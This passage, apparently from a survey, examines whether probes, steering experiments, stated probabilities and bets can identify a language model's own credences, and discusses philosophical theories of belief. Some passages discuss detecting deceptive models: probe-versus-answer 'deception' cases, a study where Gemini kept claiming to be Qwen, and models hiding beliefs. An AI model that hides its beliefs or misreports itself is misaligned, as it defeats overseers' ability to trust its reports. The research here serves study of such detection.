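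In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tested whether imposing a law of probability on activations produces good probabilities. They used questions about dice, for which the correct probabilities are known. The questions came in pairs, such as the chance of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die and the chance of rolling any other number. The training set had 1,728 such pairs, and the test set had 480 events that were not in the training set.

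The method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress an activation into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. The input is the final-layer activation at the last token of the question. In one training step, the networks learn to reconstruct this activation. In another, the method reverses the sign of the first number in the list, z, and the networks learn to reconstruct the activation for the opposite event. The method treats z as the logarithm of the odds, so the recovered probability is σ(z). Reversing the sign of z gives σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), as additivity requires. Training uses neither the correct probabilities nor the model's answers.

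Zhu and colleagues compared the results with the probabilities that Gemma-2-9B stated in words. In the table, incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite.

| Method, on test questions | Incoherence | Correlation with correct probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated probabilities, each divided by the pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
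| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-reversal step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

Sign reversal made the recovered probabilities much more coherent and slightly more accurate. Some incoherence remained, presumably because the network encodes the two questions separately and the two values of z are not exact opposites. The linear probe did far worse. It had matched the correct probabilities almost perfectly on the training questions, so it had probably memorised them.

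But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones, and dividing each stated probability by the pair's sum gave even more coherent probabilities without a probe. That calculation can't reveal anything about a credence inside the model, so the coherence of the recovered probabilities is not evidence that they do.

The method also influences how confident the readout is. Training pushes the autoencoder's z values towards a standard normal distribution, about 95% of which lies between −1.96 and 1.96, corresponding to probabilities between 0.12 and 0.88. The training objective also does not determine whether a positive z means "likely" or "unlikely", the same ambiguity as in CCS. The correlation of 0.73 shows that z is related to probability, but this evidence covers only dice and the law for opposite events.

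### How coherent are calibrated probes?

Dies and colleagues tested coherence on ordinary factual statements, using 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their three-way probes gave calibrated probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" for statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. A second probe did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P", where P is a statement the model believes and x is another statement it does not reject.

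The test uses a rule for conditionals that can be true, false or "neither". "Given x, P" is "neither" if x is false, and otherwise has the same value as P. So the conditional can't be more likely than P to be true, or more likely than P to be false. Its probability of being "neither" must be at least the probability that x is false, and at most that probability plus the probability that P is "neither". The readings in this invented example violate one of these limits.

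| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| x | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Given x, P | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The conditional has a 0.11 probability of being false, but P has only a 0.05 probability of being true. In the nearest coherent set, both values are 0.08, the conditional's other values are each 0.015 higher, and P's other values are each 0.015 lower. Dies and colleagues measure the distance as the root-mean-square change over all nine numbers, which is 0.017 here.

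At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent for any model and subject, but the typical distance from coherence was small. The median across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. Because the measure averages over nine numbers, two of them can differ by 6 percentage points even when the distance is only 0.017, as in the example.

The small distances are also weaker evidence about the model than they seem. Dies and colleagues used the same rule for conditionals to label the training data, so the labels are perfectly coherent. Probes that predict those labels accurately will be approximately coherent even if the model's own credences are not.

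The test also covers only one pair of statements at a time. Suppose a readout gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the claims that Surat is in India, in Brazil and in Kenya. Any two of these probabilities can be coherent because they add up to 1, but all three together can't be, because they add up to 1.5 and at most one of the claims is true. Dies and colleagues note that passing the test for each pair would not show that one probability distribution fits all of a model's beliefs.

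Another of their results is a plainer violation. They trained a probe on statements joined by "and" as a second way to estimate conditional probabilities. It gave different estimates for "x and P" and "P and x", which mean the same thing and must have the same probability. They used "x and P" for the main version of this analysis. Either order gives a usable readout, and coherence gives no reason to prefer one.

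Coherence favours some probe families over others. When Dies and colleagues repeated their study with support vector machines that read only the last token, they broadly reproduced the main findings. Mass-mean probes departed further from coherence, even after the same calibration step. An experimenter could reject the mass-mean probes for this reason but would still have to choose between the original probes and the support vector machines. Dies and colleagues use coherence as a standard for measuring departures, not as proof that a model has probabilistic beliefs.

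## Does the model's own use of the information pick out one readout?

A probe can be accurate, calibrated and coherent even if it reads information that the model never uses. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires a model's later computation and choices to depend on its credence, which rules out such a probe. Experimenters can test for this dependence by changing a model's activations and seeing what happens to its answers, so the standard might separate readouts that pass every other test equally well.

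### What an intervention measures

To intervene along a direction v, an experimenter runs the model up to some layer, changes the activation h to

h′ = h + a·v,

and lets the remaining layers continue from h′. The number a sets the strength of the push. The result is the change in some output, such as the probability that the next word is "TRUE". Researchers call this steering. Schouten and colleagues used it to show that a model's treatment of a hypothesis depends partly on where the premise lies along a truth direction.

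Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether Llama-2 models judge a statement true. They gave the models a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied activations from the Toronto run, one at a time, into the Chicago run. The copies that made "TRUE" more likely came from the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. They took the activations at the end of the statement to hold its truth value.

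They then steered those activations while the model judged statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". The directions came from probes trained on other subjects. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own reading, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They reported the normalised indirect effect,

NIE = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻),

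where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). D⁺ is its value for true statements, D⁻ for false ones, and D* for false ones after the push. An NIE of 0 means the push did nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. For the reverse test, they subtracted the direction from true statements. The table gives the results for probes trained on city statements and their negations.

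| Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

All three families classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But across four sets of training statements, the mass-mean direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. In 2023 this looked like a good reason to prefer mass-mean probes.

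However, the scaling gives mass-mean an advantage. A push along any other direction has the length of the mean difference multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the mean difference. If the cosine is 0.5, the push is half as long, so some of the gap may come from mass-mean's longer push.

A large effect also doesn't show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark took another mass-mean direction from nonfactual text, half ending in a probable word and half in an improbable one. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet the direction had an NIE of 0.70 from false to true in the 13B model. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so making a statement seem more probable may have been enough to change the answer.

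### General directions and specific ones

The standards of uniformity and use can favour different directions. Ying and colleagues, whose jointly trained probe worked on every kind of truth they tested, also measured which directions affect a model's answers. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction at layer 15 and recorded the change in

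log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the first change raises the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%, and the second lowers them by about 7%. The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one.

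The choice of questions may explain part of this. The questions were all factual, but the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, an experimenter who chose a readout because it was general would be choosing one the model does not use.

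### The best probe is not the best lever

To compare more fairly how well directions steer, Sadeghi and Becker limited each push so that it disturbed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. They tested their whole range of directions this way, from the covariance-corrected end to the plain mean difference. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one.

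In all three models, the directions that steered best were closer to the plain mean difference than the best probes were. Steering with the best truthfulness probe changed answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the plain mean difference. Across ten layers, three models and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment), the same pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations, although a combination also counted if the best ranges for probing and steering coincided.

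The gap depends on the prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the steering prompt for Gemma, the mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect on truthfulness. The direction that had 64% of the mean difference's effect with the instruction had a 30% larger effect than the mean difference without it.

The earlier example with two-number activations shows why the two jobs differ. The best probe in that example has weights of (2, 0.5), but turning the average false statement, (−1, −1), into the average true one, (1, 1), requires adding (2, 2). Adding (2, 0.5) instead gives (1, −0.5), which leaves the second number on the false side. If later layers use both numbers, adding (2, 0.5) will have less effect than adding (2, 2).

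So a probe that steers badly may still be reading the right quantity. Multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of all the activations gives the activation pattern that accompanies a change in its score. In the example, that matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 5), and the result is (4.5, 4.5), which points the same way as the mean difference. Pushing the activations along this pattern would test the probe better than pushing them along its weights. Most steering comparisons between probe families, including Marks and Tegmark's, use the weights.

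### Different pushes with the same effect

Suppose later layers use only the first number of a two-number activation. Adding (2, 0) to the activation then has the same effect on the model as adding (2, 5). But the same two directions can disagree when used as probes. For the activation (0.5, −1), they give scores of 1 and −4, or probabilities of 0.73 and 0.02.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that real models have the same problem. Adding a small multiple a·v of a vector v to the activation changes the outputs by approximately a·Jv, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, the vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no experiment on the outputs can show which one is "the" truth direction.

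The argument is less secure in practice because J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect after one prompt may have an effect after another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are inert, but they base this on how little the activations vary along them. They acknowledge that they did not test whether changing the activations along those dimensions would affect what later layers compute.

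They also added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, and had classifiers score the resulting text. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for a Qwen model, where anything below 0.2 counts as negligible. But in a further test with different kinds of prompt, the difference for truthfulness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to a noisy classifier.

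The full outputs also differed. A perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as steering had. The experiments therefore show that many vectors have similar effects on a trait as measured by a classifier, but they don't show that the vectors affect the model in the same way.

An experimenter can partly avoid the problem by measuring what the later layers respond to, instead of which pushes work. Pushing each entry of the activation slightly would show how sensitive the log-odds of "TRUE" are to that entry. In the example, only the first entry would have any effect, so (1, 0) is the direction the model uses. But these sensitivities are specific to one output after one prompt. In a model trained to give Bob's wrong answers, they would show how the model produces the wrong answer, which may have little to do with its credence.

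### Why an effect leaves the scale open

Even if a model certainly uses a direction, that doesn't determine how to convert a score along that direction into a credence. Suppose raising this score, s, always makes the model more likely to affirm a statement. One experimenter reads the credence as σ(s) and another as σ(3s), which is more extreme. Any intervention that raises one credence also raises the other, and the choice of formula doesn't change the model's behavior.

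The NIE doesn't help, because its end points are the average false and the average true statement. A model may be far from certain about either, so a point halfway between them need not be a credence of 0.5.

A more elaborate experiment on confidence has the same gap. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they would abstain in the second. For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues also built a steering vector from questions on which the model preferred an answer to abstaining either strongly or only weakly. Steering towards high confidence made the model abstain less often, and steering the other way made it abstain more often.

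Kumaran and colleagues describe the decision as comparing confidence with a threshold. They estimate the threshold from the model's choices, in the units of their confidence measure. If they halved every confidence value, the estimated threshold would halve too. A confidence of 0.6 against a threshold of 0.5 would become 0.3 against 0.25, and the predicted choices would not change. To determine the scale, an experimenter needs to know where the threshold should be.

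### Setting the scale with bets

Bets can supply such a threshold. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose a model can win $3 if Surat is in India and lose $7 if it is not. With a credence of p, it should accept if

3p > 7(1 − p),

which means p > 0.7. An experimenter could push the activation along the truth direction until the model was equally willing to accept or refuse. If that happened at a score of 1.2, then 1.2 would mean 0.7. Other stakes would fix other points on the scale.

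This calculation assumes that the model values a dollar won as much as a dollar lost. If losses count double, the model should accept only if 3p > 14(1 − p), or p > 0.82, and the score of 1.2 would correspond to a credence of 0.82 instead. The same choices fit both assumptions, so the experimenter has to infer beliefs and preferences together.

Bets on the opposite statement can reveal this kind of preference, because a model that has it is reluctant to bet on either side. A model with a credence of 0.7 that counts losses double will risk up to $7 to win $6 on Surat being in India, but only $3 to win $14 on the opposite. If a model with coherent credences valued gains and losses equally and had the same limit on the first bet, it would risk up to $12 to win $14 on the opposite.

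Some preferences leave no such trace. Suppose the model values a dollar twice as much if Surat is in India as if it is elsewhere. If its credence that Surat is in India is 0.54, it will accept and refuse the same bets, for and against, as a model with a credence of 0.7 that values dollars equally in both cases. This preference is odd in geography but natural in medicine, where a correct diagnosis may matter more if the patient is ill.

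Another difficulty with language models is that nobody knows whether they value imaginary money. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore assume nothing about the models' preferences and look for combinations of beliefs and decisions that no set of preferences could explain.

### Do elicited beliefs explain decisions?

Yamin and colleagues gave four models patient descriptions from four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

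If the stated probability is the belief the model acts on, its decision should add no information about the patient's true condition. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3 and diagnoses 20 of them. If those 20 are ill more often than the other 80, the model used information that its stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small amount. Knowing the true condition improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1% in some combinations and by up to 23% in others. The improvement was still statistically significant in 12 of the 16 after also accounting for the patient's description.

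Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a higher stated probability made a positive diagnosis more likely relative to a negative one. Whatever the model's preferences, the advantage of one action over another changes at a constant rate with p, so the preference should shift in only one direction as p rises. They found no significant reversals in 15 of the 16 combinations. Comparisons involving deferral had more reversals, but GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant reversals at all.

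These results support treating stated probabilities as a rough guide to what drives decisions. They can't determine the scale, because replacing every stated probability p with p², for example, would leave the results of both tests unchanged. An experimenter could run the same tests on a probe's readouts, but σ(s) and σ(3s) would give identical results.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) goes further and estimates a single belief from many kinds of response. It uses 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. Some prompts ask for a probability. Others ask for a decision and give a probability threshold, how bad one error is relative to the other, or the odds of a bet. A threshold of 33%, for instance, corresponds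 to a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm, and to a bet at 2:1.

To predict decisions across these framings, they used

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)), z is the belief and τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. If α is 0, the model is as likely to act as not when z equals τ. A nonzero α could mean that the model weighs errors differently from its instructions, or that the scale of z is wrong. Smolin and Wilder settle this by assuming that the probabilities the model states are scattered around z. Their scale therefore depends on taking the model's word for it, at least on average.

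For the most capable models, one number per case predicted the responses well. Beliefs that Smolin and Wilder inferred from one group of prompts explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses to the others. Using two numbers per case instead of one gave no detectable improvement. In weaker models, responses to different framings sometimes seemed to reflect a shared belief, but on different numerical scales.

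This is the best evidence so far that a capable model's choices depend on something like a single credence. It also suggests that an experimenter could compare probes by preferring the readout closest to z, which would be a label for the model's belief instead of the truth. But z comes from what the model states and chooses, so it would be least reliable for a model that was hiding its beliefs.

Other experiments found a weaker connection between belief and action. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, a model's stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they controlled for the probabilities of its answers, and the activations held more information than either measure. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared three models' actions in card games with the best responses to their stated beliefs. Agreement exceeded chance by 0.19 for a Qwen model and 0.17 for a Mistral model, but was 0.04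 below chance for OLMo.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used both reports and probes to estimate what agents believed as they moved through grid worlds. The agents often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. Under a strict standard of use, the unused information would not count as belief. But people also fail to act on what they believe. Okcu and colleagues note that their measurements don't identify why the agents failed in each case.

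### The probability of saying yes

If use is what matters, the probabilities of the model's own answers are an obvious rival to any probe. They need no truth labels, and the model's computation leads directly to them. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define credence this way. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that express assent, as(p), and of all those that express dissent, ds(p). The credence is

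cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40, other forms of assent 0.20, "no" 0.18, other forms of dissent 0.02, and evasive replies 0.20. Its credence is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues also suggest a simpler approximation that uses only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.40/0.58 = 0.69. They leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p", because it should be a separate question whether those words match the model's credence.

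Hofweber and colleagues don't think every language model has credences in the full sense. A false belief is defective because it is false, but a model that has only learned to predict text is working correctly if it predicts a common falsehood. Training a model to be truthful can give its internal states the further aim of being true, and they think those states may then be beliefs.

The formula produces a number between 0 and 1, but that number may not be on the same scale as the model's credence. A model with a credence of 0.7 might always give the answer it thinks more likely. It would then say "yes" with a probability close to 1, and the formula would return a credence close to 1. Another model with the same credence might say "yes" 70% of the time.

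Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their account to "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, and say it won't work for a model that can lie.

### When answers and probes disagree

A probe and the model's answer can disagree without the model lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, while the probe gives it a middling one. In what they call "deception", the probe gives the right answer a high probability and the model gives it a low one, though they don't claim that the model intends to deceive. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others. The probabilities in the table are invented.

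| Kind of disagreement | Correct answer's probability, from the probe | Correct answer's probability, from the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "Deception" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Heterogeneity, one question | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Heterogeneity, another question | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets with GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards. Probes were always more accurate. For GPT-J, the accuracies were 62.5% against 61.8% on general yes–no questions, 88.6% against 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% against 50.4% on a set of true and false claims. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the model had low confidence. Cases of "deception" were common only on the true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors.

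The probes were better calibrated too, but they had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets. A probe's higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the answer and withheld it.

Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two readouts, choosing the weights by accuracy on 500 labelled questions. This raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%, so each readout had information that the other lacked. The average is a better estimate of the truth, but no later step in the model's computation uses it.

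## Is there a fact about which credence is the model's own?

Suppose one readout gives "Surat is in India" a credence of 0.80, another gives it 0.35, and both do about equally well on accuracy, coherence and use. One of them can be right only if the model has a credence for it to match. Philosophers disagree about what credences are, even in people, and their theories imply different answers in this case.

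### One credence, measured with error

On the simplest view, the model has one credence in each statement, and every readout measures it imperfectly, as several imprecise thermometers measure the temperature of one room. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes this from the start. It models confidence as a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, and treats all wordings of an answer as one answer. Paraphrases then have the same credence by definition, so any method that gives them different numbers is wrong. However, defining credence this way doesn't show that a real model has such a distribution.

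Better support comes from how well one number predicts a model's responses. Smolin and Wilder predicted capable models' responses to many prompts from one inferred belief per case. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other responses. A common cause, such as a credence, would naturally explain why the responses vary together.

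The thermometer comparison has a weak point, however, because a thermometer maker can check the instrument against melting ice, but nobody has a statement for which they already know the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster reverses everything the uncle says and makes excellent predictions. The predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his opinions. Similarly, a probe could make accurate predictions from a model's activations without reporting the model's credences.

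Someone who believes in a single credence can reply that the uncle's own trades would reveal his opinions, and that a model's choices can likewise provide the check that its activations lack. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for a single credence depend on behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder studied only three settings.

### Several belief-like states

People sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs because they use them on different occasions. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. According to theories of fragmented belief, such a person has several separate bodies of belief, each guiding different actions. If a language model is like this, the readings of 0.80 and 0.35 could both be correct, as they might belong to different layers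 or different conversations.

Chalmers similarly suggests that a model whose verdict on an issue depends on the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief about the issue. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief but may have beliefs relative to a context.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In a set of more obviously fictional role-plays, telling the model to stop almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed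 what the model believed about itself. If so, a lie detector that compared Gemini's claim with what Gemini says in other conversations would wrongly classify the claim as a lie.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much beliefs differ between runs of the same model. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the probability. Responses from one run helped predict decisions in another, though usually less well than responses from the same run. The beliefs therefore seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the particular run.

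Credence readings can vary without the model holding several beliefs at once. People can also reach different conclusions when they think a question through twice. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person keeps even while asleep, from judgements that are active at a particular time. In a neural network, the weights would encode the dispositions and the activations would encode the judgements. A probe reads only activations, so two prompts could give different readings even if the same disposition produced both.

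Fragmentation also needs a rule for counting states. If every readout that gave a different number revealed a separate credence, the 384 readouts of the Paris sentence could reveal 384 credences, and no readout could be wrong. A defender could require each state to guide some behaviour that the others don't, but this rule may still count too many states as credences. In the models trained to give Bob's wrong answers, a late-layer signal might guide the answer without being a second belief, just as a person's plan to tell a lie is not a belief in the lie.

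### Credences as part of the best interpretation

Other philosophers ask which beliefs and desires make the best sense of the system as a whole, rather than starting by looking for a particular state inside the believer. In a version that Chalmers quotes, Lewis imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson's version uses only facts about behaviour. In Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat a system as a rational agent to predict what it will do. For AI, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, including the weights, activations, inputs and outputs.

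Smith and colleagues follow Dennett and attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. On this view, a probe reading is one piece of evidence for an interpretation, and a belief need not correspond to anything a probe could find. Their example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because its search through possible moves could produce each one separately. Similarly, a credence of 0.80 might best explain a model's choices even if no layer represents 0.80.

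Several interpretations of a model may work equally well. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and the linguist can make either translation fit by adjusting the translations of other words. Someone interpreting a language model can similarly make different beliefs fit its behavior by adjusting the desires they attribute to it. If the model refuses to bet that a statement about Surat is true, it may doubt the statement or dislike risk.

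Smith and colleagues think this problem is worse for language models than for animals. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. Even when we know a lot about someone, they say, there may be no "ground truth" about exactly which belief the person has. Suppose I arrive at work and realise I left my keycard at home. My behaviour may fit many descriptions of where I believe it is, such as on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, and perhaps no deeper fact makes one of them correct. The strength of a belief, which is what a credence measures, could be indeterminate too.

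Critics object that behaviour alone is too weak a basis for attributing beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could behave exactly like a thoughtful speaker by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. An interpreter who considered only behaviour would have to attribute the same beliefs to the machine as to the speaker. Lewis can avoid this result because his interpreter also knows how the machine works inside.

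Internal facts could rule out some interpretations of a language model, but they may not narrow them to one. According to Chalmers, most theories explain what a mental state represents by the information it carries or by how the system uses it. Few philosophers think either is enough alone, and theories based on use often leave much of what a state represents undetermined. Chalmers also thinks "belief" covers several related notions, so disagreements about which state is really the belief may be partly about words.

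### Zynda's argument

An agent's preferences may not settle which credences are its own. Some theorems in decision theory show that, if the preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one probability function, combined with suitable utilities, represents the agent as maximising expected utility. But Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that this result assumes the expected-utility formula. With another formula, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability.

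*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a version of his example. Replace each probability p with

c = 9p + 1,

and weight each payoff by c − 1 instead of by p. The table applies both methods to a bet that pays $3 if Surat is in India and loses $7 if it is not, assuming that utility is measured in dollars.

| Method | Surat is in India | Surat is not in India | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
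| Probabilities | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 × 3 − 0.20 × 7 = 1 |
| Zynda-style degrees of belief | 8.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 × 3 − 1.8 × 7 = 9 |

The second method gives every option nine times the value that the first does, so both rank the options in the same order. But the second method's degrees of belief don't add up as probabilities do. It assigns 10 to a certainty, while its degrees for "Surat is in India" and its negation add up to 11. We can't tell from preferences alone which set of numbers describes the agent's beliefs.

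One response is that expected utility best explains the agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* favours this response, but accepts that an agent's preferences could in principle be unrelated to its real beliefs. The philosopher Alan Hájek considered the objection that Zynda's representation is only a different notation. He answered that probabilities must, by definition, obey the standard axioms, and Zynda's numbers do not.

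*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* finds Hájek's answer unconvincing. Credences are states of an agent, not numbers, so 0.80 and 8.2 might represent the same state, just as 20 °C and 68 °F represent the same temperature. It sets out a range of views about when two representations say the same thing:

- Numerical realism allows only one correct set of numbers, so 0.80 and 8.2 describe different credences.

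- Scalar realism also allows the numbers to be multiplied by a constant, as in a change from fractions to percentages.

- Structural realism, which the paper prefers, also allows Zynda's numbers and even 10ᵖ, for which multiplication does the job that addition does for probabilities.

- Constructivism treats credences as a way of summarising preferences, so any two representations of the same preferences say the same thing.

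Structural realists and constructivists disagree about representations that change several parts of an agent's psychology at once. For example, an interpreter could attribute distorted credences to the agent and exactly cancel the effect on its predicted choices, either by also attributing a particular attitude to risk or by making the value of a dollar depend on where Surat is.

A structural realist holds that these interpretations describe different minds and that at most one is correct. On this view, the choices leave the credence underdetermined, but facts about the model's internal processing might settle it. A constructivist holds that there is no further fact to find. Whether the disagreement between 0.80 and 0.35 is underdetermination or indeterminacy can therefore depend on which view of credence is right.

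### What could be determinate without the number?

Measurement theory, which studies what numbers can represent, offers a way to separate facts from conventions. A feature of a measurement is meaningful if it stays the same under every equally good way of assigning the numbers. For example, it isn't meaningful to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the difference between 10 and 30 °C is twice the difference between 10 and 20 °C on both scales.

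The same test applies to readouts. The table reuses the invented probabilities for Paris and Surat and adds the ratio of their odds. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the ratio is 19/4 = 4.75.

| Readout | Paris | Surat | Verdict on Surat | More probable | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.80 | True | Paris | 4.75 |
| All scores halved | 0.81 | 0.67 | True | Paris | 2.18 |
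| All scores lowered by 2 | 0.72 | 0.35 | False | Paris | 4.75 |
| Different direction | 0.80 | 0.95 | True | Surat | 0.21 |

If the equally good readouts differ only in the scale of their scores, the verdicts and the ranking are determinate but the ratio of odds is not. If they differ only by a constant added to every score, as when a prompt template shifts all statements equally, the ranking and the ratio of odds are determinate but the verdicts may not be. If they can differ in both ways, only the ranking is determinate. Readouts that use different directions may disagree even about the ranking.

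Some models may have only a ranking. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models, whose numerical scales seemed to change with the framing, have degrees of belief that are not necessarily probabilities.

However, a ranking of enough statements can determine a numerical credence. Suppose a model treats 100 lottery tickets as equally likely to win, and is as confident that Surat is in India as that one of the first 80 tickets will win. If its ranking fits the laws of probability, its credence that Surat is in India must be 0.80. This result depends only on which statements rank equally, so halving or shifting all the scores would not change it.

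This method doesn't require assumptions about the model's preferences. But it requires the readout to put claims about lotteries and claims about geography on a common scale, and probes often need different thresholds for different subjects. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* points out that theorems about preferences don't guarantee that a probability measures an agent's confidence, let alone that a credence of 0.8 is twice as strong as one of 0.4.

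### A set of probabilities

An agent's credence might also be imprecise. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce represent an agent's state of belief by a set of probability functions, mainly because evidence is often too poor to support one number. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times may have good grounds for a credence of 0.5 in heads. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way or by how much, has no such grounds, and assigning them a credence of 0.5 would hide this difference in evidence.

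If a model's credence about Surat is the whole range from 0.35 to 0.80, neither end is the correct answer. A claim about its credence is still determinately true if it holds for every credence function in the set. For example, it is determinate that the credence is above 0.3, but not that it is above 0.5.

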